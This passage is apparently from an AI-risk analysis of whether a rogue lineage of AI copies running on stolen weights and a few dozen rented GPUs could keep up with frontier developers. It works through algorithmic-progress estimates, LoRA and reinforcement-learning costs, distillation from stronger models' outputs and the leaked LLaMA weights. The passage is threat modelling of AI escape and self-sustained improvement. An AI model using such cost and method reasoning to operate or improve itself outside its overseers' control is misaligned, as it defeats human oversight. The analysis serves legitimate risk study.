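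Lawful competitors offer a rough test of the formula. With k = 10 and a = 3, it predicts a steady lag of about ten months. Open-weight models took eight and a half months to match GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Both lags are somewhat shorter than predicted, and a more realistic k widens the gap. OpenAI's budget for research computing in 2024 was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, according to Denain and Wu's figures, which cover slightly different periods. With k = 25, the formula predicts 14 months, and a would have to be about 19 to reduce that to eight and a half.

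The shorter lag has several possible explanations. Methods may improve faster for followers than the usual estimates imply. Followers may learn from the leaders' models as well as their methods, or tune their own models to the tests. The gap between leaders' and followers' budgets may have narrowed since the period Denain and Wu examined. Only some of these would help a rogue lineage training alone, so the shorter lag may not apply to it.

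### Disputed estimates of efficiency

The whole calculation depends heavily on *a*. Estimates of *a* vary widely, partly because researchers rarely know how much computation went into a commercial model, and partly because the estimates measure different things.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, one of which is to fit a statistical model to the computation, performance and release date of many AI models. An early study by Ho and colleagues used this method and found a factor of 3 a year, and a newer one found 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists further estimates of 3 and 4. The method assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and Epoch AI accepts that the true growth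 rate might be as much as nine times slower than its statistical model suggested.

The other way is to choose a level of performance and track how the size of the smallest training run that reaches it falls over time. This is closer to the lineage's problem, but a few unusual models can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, on Epoch AI's estimate, used a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports gains from 2-fold to 400-fold using direct comparisons like this, with a median of about 10-fold, and calls the method "quite unreliable".

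*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also employs Barnett, gives some of the highest figures. The analysis grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before. Across these lines, the computation required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, with individual lines ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

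In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader blamed the high figures on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used heavy computation to make up for poor methods. The reader withdrew that objection after a rerun without the two models left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44. Other objections remained, including that developers may tune newer models to the tests and that test questions may leak into the training data. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which shift some of the computation from training to use.

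The two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. The critic forecast that the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall nearly 13-fold within a year, from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³. But the critic thought that score overstated real progress in catching up.

This catch-up rate is the relevant one for a lineage trying to recreate older models, and it may differ from the rate at which new methods advance the frontier. Followers can train on text from stronger models, and they already know the goal is achievable. The higher estimates therefore reflect help that a lineage would get only if it could use other people's models. Epoch AI's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

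The table shows how much the choice matters for a lineage with k = 1,000, when the frontier's computation grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Years until its own training matches the stolen weights | Growth of the lag after that, in months per year | Steady lag if its computation also grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 2.6 years |
| 6 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 years |
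| 10 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 years |
| 16 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 years |
| 60 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 years |

Even in the most optimistic row, the lineage has nothing better than its stolen weights for 20 months, more than twice as long as open-weight developers took to match GPT-5. If the lineage's computation stays constant while the incumbents' increases, the lag grows for every value of a, although faster progress in methods slows its growth.

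### Gains that need scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer (the design behind most current language models) one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

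Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the researchers extended the trend to 2023 budgets, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than those with little.

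That puts a lineage at a disadvantage, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their result for 2023 depends on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude, to 10²³ FLOP. The lineage's run, at a thousandth of Grok 4's computation, would use five times that much, so it would not be small by the study's standards. Both of the big changes are also public and years old, and any lineage would start with them. The main risk is that future improvements follow the same pattern and save the incumbents more computation than they save the lineage. Epoch AI calculates the gain in the study as 2.23-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. With that value of a, the lineage would need 8.6 years to match its stolen weights.

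Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered, often machine-written text, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The price of GPU-hours does not include this spending. A lineage could use published data but not data that developers keep private.

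### Chip prices and late news

The formula doesn't account for the fact that a constant dollar budget would normally buy more computation each year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. On that trend, the lineage would match its stolen weights after 4.8 years instead of 6.3 with a = 3, and after 3.2 years instead of 3.9 with a = 6.

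The H100 rental index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025 and then levelled off, but rents rose in 2026 as demand exceeded supply. H100 rents had risen by 35 per cent since January, and rents for the newer H200 by 160 per cent, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. After a 35 per cent rise, a fixed budget buys about a quarter less computing time. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, so a newcomer might not have found any at the quoted price. Incumbents with their own data centres or long contracts are less exposed to such shortages and price rises.

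The formula also assumes that the lineage learns of every new method as soon as it is invented. If it learns of them a year late, it takes a year longer to match its stolen weights, and its own models lag by about five more months with a = 3, or six with a = 6. The lineage could tolerate that. Open publication might keep the delay well below a year, but secrecy at the leading companies would lengthen it.

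If they stopped publishing altogether, the lineage would depend on open developers or on its own research, which also needs chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones took large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A lineage with 53 H100s probably couldn't have discovered such an advance itself, though it could apply one after reading about it.

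## How much can fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to old weights?

A lineage that can't yet train a better model than the one it stole can still train the stolen weights further. The gain depends on what extra training can teach the model and how much of that the original developer had already taught it.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning continues the kind of training that produced the base model, but on much less text. The trainer collects examples of good answers and adjusts the weights until the model predicts them well. A few thousand examples can noticeably change a model's behaviour. But a lineage of rogue copies has nothing better than its own work to imitate unless it finds suitable human text or a stronger model's output.

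Memory is the first obstacle for a small operator. Besides the weights, training has to store a proposed change for each weight and a running record of earlier changes. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights can take over 100 gigabytes of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes. At the same ratio of memory to weights, a model with 660 billion weights would need more than nine terabytes, which would take about 118 H100s to hold.

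Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. If a layer's weights are a grid of numbers W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, where B and A are two much smaller grids. A layer with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, training adjusts only about one million. The 64 here is called the rank, and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction, as *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

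The Turkish-language project *TUDUM* (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight model on four H200 GPUs, using rank 64. QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. A single GPU can then fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model, according to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026).

LoRA saves far less computation than memory, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes that updating a model through LoRA takes at least 85 per cent as much computation as updating all its weights.

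How much quality LoRA loses depends on how much the model has to learn. In *SRPO* (2026), which tests a training method for long reasoning, LoRA reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on a mathematics test, using about a third of the memory. *SRPO* also cites earlier work in which LoRA fell 13 per cent behind after large-scale supervised fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning LoRA does about as well as full training even at very low ranks, possibly because the model has little information to store. So a lineage could probably sharpen its model's skills on modest hardware, but teaching it two years of new software documentation would be a bigger job.

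### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to check the model's answers, but not worked solutions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, it gave its base model 32 questions and sampled 16 attempts at each. A program then checked the final answers against known answers or, for code, ran tests.

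The training signal for an attempt depends on how the other attempts at the same question went:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. If four attempts succeed and the reward counts only correctness, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

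Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, to solving 77.9 per cent. It also wrote much longer answers and checked its earlier steps more, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used another 46,000 to prepare examples and train R1, the more readable model that it released. DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At the $2.82 index price for H100s, the total would be about $415,000. A lineage with 53 H100s could supply that many GPU-hours in just under four months, but those chips don't have enough memory to train all 660 billion of R1's weights, so the lineage would have to use LoRA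 or something similar.

DeepSeek's total leaves out the cost of the base model and of experiments on a smaller model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that developing a recipe for this stage can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few training runs. For R1, that would mean $3 million to $29 million. A lineage could avoid most of this cost by following a published recipe, if the recipe suited its model.

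RL on small models costs much less. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports 160 to 240 GPU-hours for an RL run on a 4-billion-weight model, or roughly $450 to $680 at the index price. But RL uses chips inefficiently because they spend so much time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at only 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during this stage.

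The method also needs answers that a program can check, and *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a bottleneck. It suits mathematics and programming well, but not negotiation, long-term planning or judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing. A lineage might need all three of these skills.

### What a gain is worth in training compute

Researchers measure improvements from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. If a fine-tuned model that took C operations to train scores as well as an unmodified one that took C′, the gain is C′/C.

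Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected early estimates of the gains from such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The table shows four techniques that change the weights.

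| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT: learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% |
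| InstructGPT: learning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% |

The number in the InstructGPT row depends heavily on the test used. Learning to follow instructions did not make the model as capable in general as one with 3,900 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that these gains are often specific to one field, while gains from more training compute are broader. They took their numbers from other people's papers, didn't estimate the cost of human labour, and couldn't tell how much the techniques would add when combined.

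Reasoning models came later, and their gains were broader. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's older models, then used it to estimate how much compute those models would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. On a test of advanced science questions, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-4o's likely successor, was equivalent to about 9 times more training compute. Across models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, while the actual increase in training compute was less than 20 per cent. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, but benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best.

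Epoch AI estimates from two versions of Anthropic's Claude that reasoning training and longer thinking contribute about equally to that tenfold gain. Since the two effects multiply, each would be a factor of about 3.2. A lineage needs to do the training only once, but it has to do the longer thinking on every task. Claude's extended thinking made its output 10 to 20 times as long, which would take up a lot of a small lineage's hardware.

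### Ten months, once

The lag formula converts these factors into time. The frontier's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows about 15-fold a year if training runs grow fivefold and methods improve threefold. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years of frontier progress, or about 10 months. The part that comes from training equals about five months. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute grows 50-fold and the full gain equals about seven months.

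After that, the lineage's lag again grows by a month every month. Repeating the same training won't give another factor of ten, because once the model solves nearly all its practice problems, there are few failures left to learn from. Further gains of that size would need harder problems or a better method. To keep its lag constant, the lineage would need a 15-fold gain every year.

The gain is also smaller if the original developer has already done this training. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with predecessors that had none of it. Someone who stole GPT-4o in 2024 could still have gained most of the ten months, but if they had stolen GPT-5 in August 2025, the weights would already have included that gain.

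### Abilities waiting in old weights

A cheap experiment suggests that base models can have more ability than they show. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 of these examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $20 at the index price.

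| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| The same model, made to think for longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B model, trained on 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the training raised the model's score from 8 correct answers to 15. The model overtook o1-preview, which OpenAI had released only months before, on the two mathematics tests. It remained far behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more knowledge.

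Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 sample solutions were correct, so the examples seem to have taught the model how to work through problems more than particular facts. Training on all 59,000 examples brought little improvement over the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. The $20 doesn't include the cost of generating the solutions with the Google model, and a lineage without access to a stronger model would have to get its examples some other way.

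Some writers on AI safety warn that, if this pattern holds, a model stolen today will improve as other people publish methods, without anyone having to train a new base model. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024, when nobody outside a few companies knew how to make a reasoning model. By February 2025, anyone with enough hardware could have fine-tuned it on the s1 examples. A safety test in July 2024 could not have shown what the weights could do after that fine-tuning.

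The warning seems sound, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a lineage will keep up. Nous Research did turn the 405B weights into a reasoning model, Hermes 4, in August 2025, using far more than 1,000 examples. By then DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model that was much cheaper to run, had been free to download for seven months.

### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

How far a lineage could go with RL depends partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that others had trained by RL, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight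 base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

In one training run by Yue and colleagues, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but makes it lose some of the rarer ones. To check that the base model had not simply guessed the right number in one of its hundreds of attempts, they read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved on one school-level test, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

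This might happen because a question that the model never answers correctly produces no signal for RL. But the answers a model "could already produce" include ones it gives very rarely. If a model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, but it will almost certainly fail on a single attempt. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes "effective" gains, on problems the base model fails to solve within the number of attempts used in training, from "absolute" gains, on problems it still fails after so many attempts that more would add almost nothing.

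Others replied that the training had been too short. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more RL could take a model past its base. In ProRL, a 2025 experiment, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly answers Yue and colleagues, and attributes the improvement to the order in which the model is given problems.

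*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RL can add new abilities, by improving simple skills until the model can chain them together. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice raises each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the task about 35 per cent of the time. Because the model could already do each step, much of the dispute is over whether to call this a new ability, although the disagreement over ProRL's claim about problems the base model never solves is factual.

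How much fine-tuning and RL can add to old weights remains unsettled. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that both supervised fine-tuning and RL can bring out old abilities or create new ones, depending on the examples and on how far training lets the model move from its starting point. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still calls the question debated. It cites evidence that base models already check their work and backtrack, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. In one experiment it cites, starting the answer with a word such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from RL.

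A lineage would benefit either way, because reliability matters a great deal to an agent working through many steps alone. But it can't count on RL to make up for a weak base model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor, which makes programming tools, got better results after RL when it first improved the base model's predictions.

### How much the incumbents spend on it

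In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small compared with base training, but that has changed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training (all training after the base model) for a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base, and that OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis' account isn't certain, because Epoch AI thinks o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead.

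If SemiAnalysis is right, one base model supported 18 months of OpenAI's flagship releases, which is the best evidence that old weights can stay competitive. But OpenAI used increasing amounts of RL, along with staff and data that no rogue lineage would have.

Cursor built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) claims frontier-level scores on public programming tests. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute on further training as Moonshot had used on the base model.

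Cursor then trained the same Kimi weights further to make Composer 2.5, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This suggests that a follower can get close to the frontier in one speciality without training a base model. But the further training cost several times as much as the original training, whereas 1 per cent was typical in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

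The incumbents' RL also speeds up the frontier that the lineage is trying to match. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that frontier capabilities improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier RL arrived. A lineage that adopts the same methods gets a one-time gain, while the incumbents keep scaling them up.

### What happened to the leaked LLaMA weights

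In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files publicly, in what is now the best-known leak of a language model. The leak gave outsiders weights they could not have trained themselves.

Researchers soon made cheap fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. In March, a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers that they had generated with an OpenAI model. This version, Alpaca, cost less than $600. Later that month, another academic team made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, for about $300. In May, the QLoRA paper introduced Guanaco, a version of the 65-billion-weight LLaMA fine-tuned in a day on a single GPU.

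Vicuna's developers asked GPT-4 to grade its answers and reported over 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, and Guanaco reached 99 per cent on the same questions. But such grading favours fluent, well-organised answers, and in later tests models of this kind copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. The leak was also only partly responsible for these models, since university groups could get LLaMA lawfully. It mattered most for hobbyists, who could now run and modify the resulting models.

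Hardly anyone kept improving the original LLaMA weights for long. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed most commercial use, and Vicuna's developers built a version on it within weeks. Nous Research moved its Hermes series from LLaMA to Llama 2 and then to Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released that September. The developers kept their training examples and software and reused them on each new base model. Spending another few hundred dollars on fine-tuning brought more improvement with a newer base than with the leaked one.

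## Can it learn from the outputs of stronger models?

Alpaca and Vicuna, early models fine-tuned from LLaMA, were trained on answers written by OpenAI's models. Rogue AI copies could do the same with each new model they can query. Unlike a fixed set of practice problems, this source of training data improves whenever someone releases a better model.

### Probabilities and text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token accordingly. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. In the original form of distillation, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a "student" model learns to reproduce all three numbers and not only the answer. The probability of token i is

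q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where z_i is the token's score and T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probabilities spread. At T = 1 they are 90, 8 and 2 per cent. At T = 2 they become 69, 21 and 10, so the less likely tokens count for more in training. The student adjusts its weights until its own probabilities come close to the teacher's, usually while also learning to predict the correct answer.

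The extra numbers help because they contain much more information than the right answer alone, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains. Here, the student learns from them that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

But this method needs the teacher's probabilities for every token, which in practice usually means having its weights. Someone who can only question the teacher gets just text. They can collect questions, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers and fine-tune the student on the rest. Each token in those answers is one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student would see "Canberra" nine times out of ten and need many more examples to learn the relative probabilities of "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

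Most of what people now call distillation is this second kind. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests calling it "synthetic data" instead.

### From style to ability

Early results with text alone were disappointing. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, these models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters had missed the errors in them.

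Two of the paper's other results have held up better than the claim in its title. Using a larger base model helped far more than training on more ChatGPT text. Imitation also worked on a narrow task. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling those in one test of factual knowledge quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

DeepSeek's experiment two years later used stronger base models and 29 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues' largest set. For most of the examples, DeepSeek had a version of its R1 reasoning model attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions, with their working. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and mathematics and code made up 92 per cent of those tokens.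 DeepSeek then fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the full set two or three times, without any reinforcement learning.

The table gives the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for the teacher and five of its students, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, science (%) | AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | MATH-500, mathematics (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
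|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 71.5 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 65.2 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 62.1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 59.1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 49.1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 33.8 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 49.9 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |

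These students learned more than style, since all four tests have answers that a program can check. But their gains were uneven. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25 per cent. The 32-billion-weight student beat that score by 80 per cent as much as R1 did, the 7-billion-weight one by about half as much and the smallest by a fifth as much. Some of that improvement over guessing comes from the base models, which had already learned some science before DeepSeek trained them.

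DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) on the same 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 55.0 per cent on GPQA and 47.0 per cent on AIME, well below the distilled student. So a small operator with a good teacher would do better to train its model on the teacher's solutions than to have the model find solutions through RL.

DeepSeek trained the student models on text that R1 generated, so an outsider who could see R1's written reasoning could have done the same. Epoch AI describes the students as having learned from R1's full output probabilities, but DeepSeek itself describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated examples.

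### What a student costs

Suppose the teacher's owner charges $20 per million tokens. Four billion tokens, slightly less than DeepSeek's set, would cost $80,000. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass through them with a 32-billion-weight student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The Grok 4 run took about 650,000 times as much compute as one pass. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, the pass takes about 530 hours on one H100 and costs $1,500 at the rental index price used earlier. Three passes cost $4,500, and a lineage with 53 H100s could finish them in about 30 hours.

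The examples therefore cost much more than the training. They would cost even more if many of the teacher's answers were wrong, because the buyer pays for those too. Running an open-weight teacher would be cheaper. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours, which it values at $10,000, to create its examples.

These costs don't include training the base model, which Alibaba had already paid for. They also cover training only one student model on the outputs of one teacher. To keep up, the lineage would have to pay again for each new generation, and perhaps more each time, since examples of an agent working for hours are longer than solutions to mathematics problems.

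### Three ways to offset a tenfold gap

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' computing power could make up for the shortfall. The ratio is realistic for lawful companies, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Ho considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and distilling their models. For each, he asks whether it helps the developer with less computing power more than its rival, because the gap stays the same if both gain equally.

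Ho thinks invention more likely favours richer developers, although scarcity encourages it too. A poorer developer has more reason to save computation and loses less money when a risky design fails. But testing ideas takes computing power, and richer companies have more of it. They also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Some methods, such as the transformer, save more computation in larger runs. Ho also observes that modern language models and reasoning models both came from companies with a great deal of computing power.

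Followers can copy a leader's methods quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower has to work out which details matter and then run its own training, which might take three months while the leaders keep improving. Leaders copy too, and open developers make it easy for them. Ho therefore doubts that copying gives the poorer side anything close to a tenfold advantage.

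Distillation favours a rogue AI that is behind the frontier, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from. The size of this advantage is hard to measure. Models distilled from R1 appear to have saved several orders of magnitude of base-model training computation when judged by MATH scores, but only several-fold when judged by GPQA. Ho puts more weight on broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. That is an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since Olmo 3's developers changed other things too. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56 per cent of the time, although OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

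Ho "weakly" guesses from this that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. He expects much larger savings for anyone who wants only a single narrow ability.

The lag formula gives some independent support to the "several times" estimate. It predicted that open-weight developers would take 14 months to match GPT-5, but they took eight and a half. Distillation would explain the whole difference if it cut the computation they needed by a factor of 3.7, though faster progress in methods could also explain it.

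A threefold saving would help only modestly if a lineage trained from scratch with a thousandth of the frontier's computation. If methods improve threefold a year, the lineage would match its stolen weights after 5.3 years instead of 6.3. Distilling into the weights it already has, or into a downloaded base model, makes much more sense.

### Why the student stays behind

A student model that imitates its teacher perfectly becomes as good as the teacher, but imitation doesn't train it to be better. Students usually end up worse than their teachers. Hinton and his co-authors noted in 2015 that a small model typically can't match its teacher's probabilities exactly. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad range of abilities.

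A student can surpass its teacher on tasks with checkable answers. If a teacher solves a type of problem 60 per cent of the time and makes five independent attempts at each problem, at least one attempt succeeds on 99 per cent of them. A student trained only on the successful attempts might therefore be right more often than the teacher is on a single attempt. Students can also learn from several teachers and then go through RL. DeepSeek skipped RL for its students but expected it to improve them substantially.

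Examples of general ability are harder to filter. No program can reliably pick the better of two business plans or tell which of a model's beliefs about the world are false, so the student copies the stronger model's mistakes along with its correct answers. The student also learns only about situations that appear in the examples. R1's students were trained on little besides mathematics and code. To produce a good all-round agent, a lineage would need examples from the stronger model covering nearly everything an agent might encounter.

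Small losses in accuracy matter more in long tasks. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its student 98 per cent. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, the teacher succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the student 13 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their errors, so the difference would usually be smaller, but a student that looks nearly equal on short questions may still be much worse at tasks that take a day.

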